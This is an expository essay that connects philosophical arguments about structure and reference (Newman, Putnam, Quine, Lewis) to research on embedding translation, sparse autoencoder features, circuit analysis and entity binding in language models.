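The mathematician Max Newman saw in 1928 that isomorphisms are too easy to find. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Suppose a map has dots A, B and C, with a road from A to B and another from B to C. We can pair the dots, in order, with a spoon, a cat and the number 7, and define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the cat and between the cat and 7. The map is then isomorphic to these three things.

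The same construction works for any pairing *f*. If we define *S* to hold between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*, the pattern matches by definition. So to say that the things in the world stand in *some* relation with a certain pattern is to say only that there are enough of them. Iwan Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that if a structural match were sufficient for representation, any structure would count as a representation, and what it represented would be radically indeterminate.

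Hilary Putnam applied this to whole theories in the 1970s. Suppose scientists had an ideal theory, consistent and in agreement with every observation anyone could make. Logicians have proved that a consistent theory of the usual formal kind has a model, a set of things with relations among them that make all its sentences true. If the theory requires infinitely many things and the world contains infinitely many, the theory has a model the same size as the world. Putnam pairs the members of the model with the things in the world and carries the relations across, as Newman did. Under this interpretation, the theory's words refer to things in the world and all its sentences are true. So if an interpretation has only to make the theory true and fit the observations, an ideal theory can't be false. Unlike Davidson's shadow argument, which shuffles a correct interpretation, Putnam's doesn't need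 a correct one.

### Which relations count

A natural reply to Newman is that only some relations count, either those that play a causal role or those that Lewis would call eligible. The distance between two towns affects how long it takes to walk between them, whereas the spoon, the cat and 7 are related only by being listed together. Restricting relations in this way rules out most of the trivial matches, so finding that two structures match becomes a real discovery.

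Putnam objected, much as Davidson did, that we can reinterpret "causal" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis answered in 1984 that Putnam had misunderstood the restriction, which requires the relations to *be* causal or natural, whatever our sentences about causation and naturalness mean. This answer seems right if there are facts about what causes what whether or not anyone describes them, and doubting that there are would raise problems well beyond reference.

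The reply doesn't need an interpreter, but it does need facts about use, so structure alone no longer fixes content. Suppose the distances between the dots on a hiking map match the distances between some huts and, because the country is flat, match the walking times equally well. Both relations are natural, so naturalness doesn't decide between them. But if hikers use the map only to work out when they will arrive, that is a reason to say it represents walking times. This use doesn't require an interpreter, because it doesn't depend on anyone studying the hikers.

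Most structural theories of representation include such a condition. Williams explains that they require the system to exploit the match, so its success at a task depends on how closely its internal structure resembles the things the task is about. His main example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the animal is still and find a short route to its goal. If the connections don't match the layout of the maze, the rat takes a longer route, which gives us a reason to say that the network misrepresents this maze rather than accurately representing another.

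### Two embedding spaces without a dictionary

Newman's matches are easy to find because he may choose the relations to suit the pairing. If we fix the relations first, how many pairings preserve them is an empirical question. Text embedding models provide a good test. Such a model turns text into a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two models can assign vectors with nothing in common to the same sentence, and then a program built for one model's vectors cannot use the other's.

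Researchers had already matched words across languages by comparing the geometry of their vectors, without parallel text. In that task, most words in one vocabulary have a counterpart in the other, but two samples of sentences may have no sentences in common.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator for this harder case and called it vec2vec. They took a million short texts from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, and embedded them with one model. They embedded a million different texts from the same collection with another. Small networks carry the vectors of each model into a shared space and out again into either model's space. The researchers trained them to meet four conditions:

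- A further network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector carried into the shared space and back out to its own space should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- Two vectors should be about as similar after translation as before.

No condition mentions what any text is about, or pairs a text in one set with a text in the other.

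To test the translator, they embedded new texts with both models, translated one model's vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the other model came from the same text. The models included GTR, E5, GTE, Stella and Granite. E5, GTE and Stella all derive from the language model BERT, and their vectors are so similar that the nearest one is almost always right even without translation. The impressive results are for pairs of models with different origins, where untranslated vectors do no better than guessing. The table gives the range of results for those pairs, and for pairs that include CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text.

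| Test | Nearest vector came from the same text |
|---|---|
| Texts like those used in training | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 60% |
| From a text-only model to CLIP | 0% to 35% |
| From CLIP to a text-only model | 0% to 72% |

Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues repeated it fifteen times for two unrelated models, only three runs reached 80% accuracy. Their main results come from the best of several runs. For one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero when they dropped either the condition on similarities or the one on translating there and back.

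### Later attempts

A simpler procedure by Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, makes the connection with isomorphism explicit. He sorts each model's vectors into clusters, with no text in common, and calculates how similar the cluster centres are to one another. This gives two tables, *S*ᴬ and *S*ᴮ. He then looks for the pairing *π* of clusters that makes

Σ *S*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) · *S*ᴮ(*π*(*i*), *π*(*j*))

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters. With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 billion billion pairings. Dar conjectures that the similarities contain enough information to identify the right one uniquely, in other words that the clusters aren't arranged like the corners of an equilateral triangle. One attempt often isn't enough, so he combines many, then fits a map that is close to a rotation and refines it. He reports that it does as well as vec2vec or better, using 60,000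 texts where vec2vec used two million.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran both methods on ten pairings of text models in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026) and added a method of their own. They scored each method by the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translation than the right one does, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. They averaged over all runs, because without paired examples a researcher can't tell which run to keep. On five of the ten pairings, vec2vec scored at or near the level of guessing. The other two methods averaged 0.0003 or less. The rerun used a quarter as many texts as the original experiment, so it isn't an exact repetition. But the near-perfect scores of the simpler methods suggest that a good match exists for these models and that vec2vec fails to find it because it searches badly.

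The match between images and captions is much rougher. Across 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, the new method averaged 0.154. With about 40,500 captions to choose from, this means that some 6,200 wrong ones lie closer to a picture than its own caption. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scores 0.0006. The rough match still let the researchers sort photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. They also tried fourteen other pairings, mostly of scientific data, and six came out close to guessing, including one that paired pictures of galaxies with the galaxies' spectra.

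One of their partial successes looks much like Quine's rival manuals. They had measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility for cells from four laboratory cell lines. In a typical run, the method separated all four lines but swapped two of them, matching BJ in each set of measurements to K562 in the other. Presumably the pattern of similarities among the four groups fits almost as well with those two swapped. The researchers know the swap is a mistake because both measurements came from the same cells. Someone with only the unpaired data would have seen four distinct groups and no sign of an error. Schnaus and colleagues say more generally that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align, because the usual measures of similarity need matched examples.

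### Do models converge on one geometry?

These methods could succeed only if independently trained models organise texts in similar ways. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models represent data more similarly as they become larger and more capable, because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking, across many inputs, whether pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

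If "convergence" means agreement about the whole geometry, the evidence for it is weaker than *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) suggests. That paper calls the evidence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are.

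The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that global convergence can vanish because of how the correction treats a score that is already the maximum over many layers, so the question remains open. Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate the scale of a comparison from what it compares. They find that models converge on which items are linked, both locally and across the whole space, but match less closely when distances are also compared.

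Which of these is right matters for determinacy, for the same reason that it mattered whether we counted the lengths of the triangle's sides. If two models share only facts about which items are neighbors, more pairings may preserve what they share than if they also share distances.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what they represent. Landau and Keren point out that measures of alignment can't solve Fodor's disjunction problem, since two models can both treat a badly lit horse like a dog, whether or not that is a mistake.

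### What a match between two systems leaves open

For text models, the best evidence now counts against Quine's doubt that independent translators would produce interchangeable manuals. Two methods that search differently, and use no paired examples, both translate almost perfectly between most of the model pairs tested. If many very different translations had fitted equally well, we would expect different runs to produce different ones, as may have happened with the two cell lines.

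A defender of Quine can point out that the researchers made the task easier. The models all learned from human writing, much of it in English, and the two samples came from the same collection of texts. The simpler methods also consider only rotations and maps close to them, so they would miss a rival that needed the compensating adjustments of Quine's manuals. The experiments therefore don't prove that no rival exists, but they do remove one reason for expecting rivals, which was that internal relations seemed too weak to pick out anything.

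The vectors also represent whole passages, so an experiment that matches them is relevant mainly to Quine's stronger thesis about sentences and only slightly to his thesis about reference.

Matching single words or features wouldn't help with reference either. Suppose *f* translates system A into system B, and *r*(*b*) is what a state *b* of system B stands for. If *f* translates correctly, a state *a* of system A stands for *r*(*f*(*a*)). Let *p* be any permutation of the things in the world, such as the one that swaps Wilt and the Titanic. If we reinterpret both systems so that *b* stands for *p*(*r*(*b*)) and *a* stands for *p*(*r*(*f*(*a*))), *f* is unchanged and *a* and *f*(*a*) still stand for the same thing, so the translation is as good as it was before.

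Jha and colleagues did extract information about the world from translated vectors. For some pairs of models, a program that reconstructs text from vectors recovered some information from as many as 80% of a sample of company emails. But the program translates the vectors into English, the home language, which the reader already understands and takes at face value.

A structural theorist will answer that we should match a system to the world directly, which is a better proposal than the permutation argument suggests. If the match has to preserve natural relations, exchanging Wilt and the Titanic breaks it, because only the Titanic lies two miles under the sea. Most permutations fail this test. The exceptions are automorphisms of the world itself, such as exchanging the two matching Earths in Jackman's story, where no structural theory can determine which planet's cat a man is talking about.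 We have no reason to think that our universe has such a symmetry, but a network roughly mirrors only small parts of the universe, and those can be symmetrical even if the whole is not.

### Structural correspondence in language models

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually replies to one of the islanders in the other's place. They think the octopus can't know what "coconut" means because it has never come across one, and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. The octopus is arguably connected to coconuts indirectly, through the people who write about them, but Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. A structural theory seems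 to avoid this problem, because a map can match a place that the mapmaker has never visited.

There is some evidence of such matches. Abdou and colleagues compared the states that colour words produce in three language models with a standard three-dimensional chart of how people see colours. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence, in which words for similar colours tend to produce similar states. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in language models along which the activity for an event falls between that for earlier events and that for later ones. But reversing the whole of history would preserve betweenness, so betweenness alone doesn't determine which end of the direction means "later". For that, we have to look at how the model uses the direction, for instance when it answers which of two events came first.

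The harder problem for a structural theory is that texts have structure too. People who write about colours use "crimson" and "scarlet" in similar contexts because the colours are similar. A model might mirror the pattern of word use, and match the colours only because the word use does. Williams thinks that only exploitation can exclude this possibility, meaning that the match with the colours has to help explain how the model succeeds at some task. A model that only receives and produces text doesn't obviously have any tasks that involve colours. He still considers it a real empirical possibility that such models represent things outside language.

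Whether a model's internal layout counts as mistaken can depend on the model's task, as we can see when the texts it learns from are wrong. Reno, Nevada is west of Los Angeles, but many people suppose it is east because Nevada is east of California. Suppose a model's internal layout of American cities puts Reno to the east, as careless writers do. If the model's task is to predict what people write, the layout helps it, and there is nothing to call an error. If developers have also trained it to answer geography questions correctly, the same layout makes it fail, and it is natural to say that the model has put Reno in the wrong place.

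## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Theories that explain content by structure, causes or use all depend on first identifying which parts of a system have content. These parts are easy to find on a map because the dots are separate marks, but nothing in a network's activation vector marks where one feature ends and another begins. Quine's linguist had to divide recorded speech into words before translating any of them. Researchers who ask what a feature represents have likewise already divided the activations into features. If they could have divided them differently, they might have been asking about different vehicles of content.

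### Exact reconstruction doesn't choose a dictionary

Leaving out the constant vector, we can write an activation vector *h* in terms of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as

*h* = *Ds*,

where the columns of the matrix *D* are the directions in the dictionary and *s* lists their strengths. Let *M* be any invertible matrix, which mixes the items in a way that we can undo. Then

*h* = *Ds* = (*DM*)(*M*⁻¹*s*).

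So *DM* is a second dictionary, with strengths *M*⁻¹*s*, and it reconstructs every activation vector exactly as well as the first. With two directions *u* and *v*, for example, we can use their sum and difference instead:

*su* + *tv* = ½(*s* + *t*)(*u* + *v*) + ½(*s* − *t*)(*u* − *v*).

Joshi and colleagues point out that if *u* is labeled "speech" and *v* "music", each of the new items blends the two, and the quality of the reconstruction gives no reason to prefer the unblended pair. A permutation of reference keeps the same words and changes what they stand for, whereas these two dictionaries differ even in their items, which correspond to the words.

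Sparsity can favour one dictionary over the other. If an input usually contains speech or music but not both, most activation vectors are multiples of *u* or of *v*. The original dictionary needs one item to represent each of these vectors, while the mixed dictionary needs two. Researchers therefore train autoencoders to keep few items active, either by penalising the total strength of the active items or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. Dictionaries that differ only in the order or scale of their items are equally sparse, but this doesn't matter because they divide the activations in the same way.

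### An "animal" item that is silent on dogs

Optimizing for sparsity doesn't always produce the dictionary we expect. Suppose a network's activation vector is *a* + *d* when the text mentions a dog and *a* when it mentions any other animal. Two dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly.

| Dictionary | Items active for a dog | Items active for another animal |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *d*} | *a* and *d* | *a* |
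| {*a*, *a* + *d*} | *a* + *d* | *a* |

If a quarter of the animals are dogs, the first dictionary uses 1.25 items on average and the second uses 1. So sparsity favours the second, in which the item *a* is active for every animal except dogs. Someone who sampled the texts that activate *a* would find cats, horses and sparrows, and would probably label it "animal".

Researchers call this feature absorption, because the dog item has absorbed part of the job of the animal item. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, present a calculation by Chanin and colleagues that shows how training can lead to it. For any number *δ* between 0 and 1,

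*a* + *d* = (1 − *δ*)*a* + (*d* + *δa*).

The strengths on the right are 1 − *δ* and 1, so the total strength for a dog is 2 − *δ*. As *δ* rises from 0 to 1, the penalty falls and the reconstruction stays exact, so training by small improvements can move from the first dictionary to the second. Many implementations keep all directions the same length. If *a* and *d* are perpendicular and equally long, this raises the penalty for the combined item from 1 to about 1.4, which is still less than 2.

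The second dictionary is accurate if we label its item *a* "animal other than a dog". But suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum that measures how far the activation vector extends along *a*, and *d* is perpendicular to *a*. The layer then gets the same result for dogs as for cats, so it uses the information that something is an animal. {*a*, *d*} therefore better describes what the layer does. So there can be a fact about which division the network uses, even when sparsity favours the other one.

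Chanin and colleagues found a real example of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One item in the autoencoder's dictionary was active on most words beginning with S, but on "short" a separate item specific to that word was active instead. When they removed the "short" item, the model's preference for the correct first letter, measured in raw output scores, fell by more than 6 points, while removing any other item changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" item. So the model still had the information about the first letter, and the autoencoder had included it in the item for "short". Across many dictionaries, they estimated that absorption affected up to about 35% of cases, though the estimate depends on thresholds they set by hand.

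Rewarding sparsity can also produce extra features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 random items scored better on error and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two. These results show a fault in the autoencoder, since its training rewards dictionaries that we know are misleading, either from how the data were generated or from interventions.

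### Small and large dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test for completeness, researchers trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added item improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the item duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and the researchers could swap it for its counterparts. They found many items of both kinds. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the items that had no close counterpart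 reduced the error by about 10%. This shows that small dictionaries omit some information, but an omission doesn't put them in conflict with larger ones.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the items in a dictionary are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into other items. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent a blue square with two of them, while a larger dictionary with nine items, one for each combination, needs only one. To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 items, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained about 55% of the variation among those directions, using about four items for each. The direction for Einstein broke down into items including scientists, Germany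 and famous people.

Those three would fit Max Planck equally well, so the direction must contain something else that distinguishes Einstein from him. Shi and colleagues add that using a second autoencoder to decompose the first one's dictionary doesn't test the network's own activations or intervene on them. So we don't know whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these pieces. Even if it does, features can be real without being atomic. A page contains both words and letters, so listing its words is compatible with listing its letters.

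Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an autoencoder size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, but their results are evidence against the idea that training a larger autoencoder would reveal a unique list of smallest units. The results don't show whether the network uses colour and shape separately. Researchers could test this by changing only the colour and checking whether the later layers respond in the same way for every shape.

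### The same data with a different seed

If dictionaries of the same size also differ, the reason can't be that one describes the network in finer detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 items each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights.

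The items come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for the directions that detect each item and the directions that reconstruct it. They counted an item as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 items, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the items in each still appeared in no other.

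In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that dictionaries can be much more consistent if researchers choose their design carefully. They report a consistency score of 0.80 for language models, but the studies measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, 3,072 items | Share with a similar item in the other dictionary, where several may have the same match | 94% |
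| Paulo and Belrose, 32,768 items | Share with a similar partner, paired one to one | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, 131,000 items | The same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Average similarity of partners, paired one to one | 0.80 |

The average similarity can be 0.80 even if only half the items pass the threshold of 0.7, as would happen if half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6. So the results can all be correct. The choice of matching rule probably explains little of the gap between the first two rows, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same figure when they allowed items to share a match. Size and design seem to matter more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training, and that autoencoders that penalize the total strength of active items agree more than those that fix the number of active items.

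Many of the unshared items have clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other dictionary was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. But a clear description is weak evidence that the network has the feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with directions fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 on an automatic test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

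Quine's argument requires rivals that are equally good by the best available standard, and two runs with different seeds may not produce equally good dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, although better ones may exist elsewhere. A run stuck in a local optimum has failed to find the best dictionary. Longer training brings the runs closer together, so at least part of the disagreement is a fault of the method.

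### When the data fix the dictionary

Mathematicians call a set of features identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it up to harmless changes such as reordering. Several recent theorems give conditions for this. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that a network mixes a set of true features into a smaller number of dimensions, and that the features occur independently and equally often. They also assume that features sharing a dimension interfere negatively with each other. If the features are so rare that two almost never occur together, and the dictionary has as many items as there are features, then only the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error.

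When several features are active together, the autoencoder can fail to recover them. In one example, the first feature has its own dimension, and the second and third point in opposite directions along another. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third mostly cancel. The autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature appears weaker than the first, though it is the strongest, and the third appears inactive.

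Cui and colleagues treat this as the autoencoder's failure, but strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same vector. Later layers that receive only this vector can't respond differently to the two cases. Someone who explains content by causes can say that the vector represents 1.0 and 0.8, since features with those strengths produced it, but someone who explains content by use has no reason to say so. The problem is no longer with the autoencoder, since the two theories of content disagree about whether there is a fact for it to find.

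Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a result that allows many features at once. It says that two autoencoders will find nearly the same dictionary, and nearly the same strengths for each input, if they meet these conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation vector accurately.
- The items that the data bring together are distinct enough, which roughly means close to perpendicular.
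- Items occur in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together and each can be the only item that two inputs have in common.
- The strengths of the active items vary freely enough.

The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. But the dictionary {*a*, *d*} fails the third condition, because any two inputs that share *d* also share *a*. The dictionary {*a*, *a* + *d*} meets it. Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem concerns whether separate runs agree, not whether they find the true features. Here the condition for agreement rules out the dictionary that may describe how the network itself uses "animal" and allows the one whose second feature absorbs "animal".

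They also show that runs can agree on a dictionary and still disagree on which items are active. Suppose a dictionary contains the perpendicular directions *u* and *v* together with their sum and difference. Then

2*u* + *v* = *u* + (*u* + *v*) = 1.5(*u* + *v*) + 0.5(*u* − *v*).

The expressions each use two items and give the same vector. A dictionary needs to meet something like the second condition to rule this out.

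On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, separate runs of their best autoencoder agreed almost perfectly. After one-to-one pairing, the average similarity between runs was 0.999, and of the items that either run used for an input, both used 99.7%. On Pythia 160M the same design reached only 0.797 and 37.5%, slightly worse than a standard autoencoder. They blame the training procedure, because this design reconstructed the activations better than the others. That may be right, but it is also doubtful that real networks meet the theorem's conditions. Dogs and animals aren't the only pair of features where one requires the other. The theorem also needs small errors on almost every input, but Shi and colleagues report that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in its activations, which leaves a good deal unexplained.

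Even a perfect training procedure would leave some ties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This may be ordinary underdetermination. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sentiment and topic always change together, and the remedy is to find texts in which only one changes. But if no possible input could separate two features, and no later layer treated them differently, it is hard to see what would make them two features rather than one.

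### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

There may also be more than one good answer to which steps a network goes through. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

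They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring the gates to fit together, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two algorithms for computing XOR and searching for neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always gave the same output. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

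The researchers already know every weight in this network and can compute every activation, so gathering more evidence about it won't help in the usual way. In this respect they are in the position Soames describes when he supposes that we know all the physical truths. But the tests they applied use only some of the facts available to them.

A circuit passes the test if it *could* do the job alone. A healthy person can live with either kidney alone, but both are in fact cleaning her blood. Likewise, the 85 circuits can all be sufficient without being rival accounts of what the whole network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out.

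Many of the interpretations also come from requiring each neuron to be described as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat any value above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if we treat only values above 1.5 as true. Later neurons rule out some of these thresholds, but a better description is that the neuron counts its true inputs, which explains why both gates seemed to fit.

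These replies leave part of the problem unsolved. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. However, training a network to compute more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. An explanation of a network that does more has to account for more, so we may learn little about a language model from counts in a network with one tiny task. But nobody has shown that the numbers become small, and in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

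### Maps that do the computing

Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow. A map specifies which activations correspond to which values of a variable in the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, but causal abstraction, their definition of a correct match, doesn't require maps to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

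A simplified case makes this less surprising. Suppose every input gives a network a different activation vector. A map can then be a huge table that lists, for each vector, the value the algorithm would have reached for that input, even if the network never computes it. To change that value, we can use the map to substitute a vector that leads the network to the output the algorithm requires. The map does the computing here and, as with Newman's matches, we succeed only because we tailor the map to the algorithm.

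Sutter and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. One such assumption is that the encoding is linear, and it has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that as of 2025 there was no known case of a language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly. But it also mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear code, where a rule allowing only linear maps would miss real structure.

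Lewis's reply to Putnam suggests a better restriction. The network has to be able to use a value, so we should allow only maps that its later layers could compute. Whether they could is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on which maps we prefer. This restriction excludes the huge table but doesn't settle every case. One layer can extract less than five layers together, so whether a value counts as available may depend on how much later computation we include. The theorem shows that matching an algorithm is trivial when any map is allowed. It would show indeterminacy only if no fact about the network favoured some maps over others.

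### What all good decompositions share

Davidson held that the facts about meaning are what all acceptable theories have in common, and Joshi and colleagues apply a similar test to networks. They cite Quine and Davidson to show that evidence may only narrow the options to a class of equally good interpretations. On their view, a feature's meaning is fixed if the feature is the same in every solution that fits equally well, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling.

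What the two dictionaries of dogs and animals share depends on what we compare. Both contain the direction *a*, but it is active for dogs in only one of them. They also share the plane that contains *a* and *d*, and every difference between inputs that shows up in that plane. An exact rule converts either dictionary into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Something similar may hold for dictionaries trained from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, found that the items that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable items have little effect individually, but together they tend to lie in the same small subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues think the runs capture the same information along different axes. If so, the runs share subspaces, and many single directions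 within them are largely arbitrary, like the numbers on a scale.

But what dictionaries have in common isn't a reliable guide to the facts. If every accurate dictionary counts as good, then every *DM* counts, and they may share only the space they span. If only the sparsest count, they may all share the same mistake, such as an animal item that doesn't activate on dogs. Runs can also agree because they started from the same place. Shi and colleagues report that Brzozowski and Chung found this in one type of autoencoder, which had seemed unusually stable because every run started from the same directions. The advantage disappeared when the runs started independently.

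The test can also exclude too much. About a third of the items in Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries appeared in only one of them. If even a few of these correspond to something the network uses, a rule that accepts only what all the dictionaries share will reject real features. Adding another poor dictionary can only shorten the list of accepted features. Davidson's idea applies to theories that are as good as any could be, and we can't yet say that of any dictionaries.

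So we need a standard for good decompositions that comes from the network, and the obvious candidate is how later layers use the activations. Judging decompositions this way can give very different results from judging them by reconstruction accuracy. Braun and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also discuss, found a direction that varied a great deal but had no effect on the output after the first position in a text. An autoencoder trained for accurate reconstruction devoted 593 items to this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

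Some questions about features may have no answer even by this standard. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane. In Mistral 7B, changing the activations in that plane alone had most of the effect of changing the whole layer. A dictionary of single directions needs several items to cover the circle, and many placements of them are equally good. If the later layers use only a day's position on the circle, and no pair of axes has a special role, there could be no fact about which axes are the features, even though there is a fact about which day each position stands for.

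## When active features amount to a proposition

Even a correct list of the features active in a network might not show what the network represents as being the case. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, and points out that its content could be *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Adding a feature for *don't* wouldn't be enough, since "Kill the weeds, don't kill the humans" and "Kill the humans, don't kill the weeds" would activate the same features. Like Russell's list of A, difference and B, a list of active features leaves out how the items are combined.

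The same thing happens in a harmless form whenever a text mentions two people. "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru" and "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy" contain the same names, countries and verbs. A network could avoid the problem by having a separate feature for each whole proposition, but with 50 names and 50 countries it would need 2,500 features just to represent who lives where. Chalmers thinks networks cannot encode all propositions this way. Williams and colleagues list as a research question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

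### Tags that link a name to a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models solve the problem by adding a kind of tag. A model computes an activation vector for each word it reads and can draw on all of these vectors later. In the example, the vectors for the names and countries would be

Greg: *f*(Greg) + *b*₁  Italy: *g*(Italy) + *c*₁

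Laura: *f*(Laura) + *b*₂  Peru: *g*(Peru) + *c*₂

Here *f* and *g* give the part of the vector that depends on the word. The tags *b*₁ and *c*₁ match each other, as do *b*₂ and *c*₂. To answer "Where does Laura live?", the model looks for the country whose tag matches Laura's.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta. Each passage placed one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, and was followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. When they altered the model's position signals so that the two names moved past each other, its answers hardly changed. So the model wasn't just choosing the country nearest to the name.

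A more direct test was to exchange the tags. The difference between the vectors for the second name and the first, averaged over hundreds of passages with different names, should be roughly *b*₂ − *b*₁, because the names cancel out. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first name's vector and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the countries, and then for names and countries together. Exchanging both should restore the original pairs.

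| Change to the activations | Answers that fit the original passage, first person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97% to 98% | 100% |

The same names and countries are active in every row, so a list of them would leave out how they are paired. Changing the pairing changes the answers, which is good evidence that the model itself uses it.

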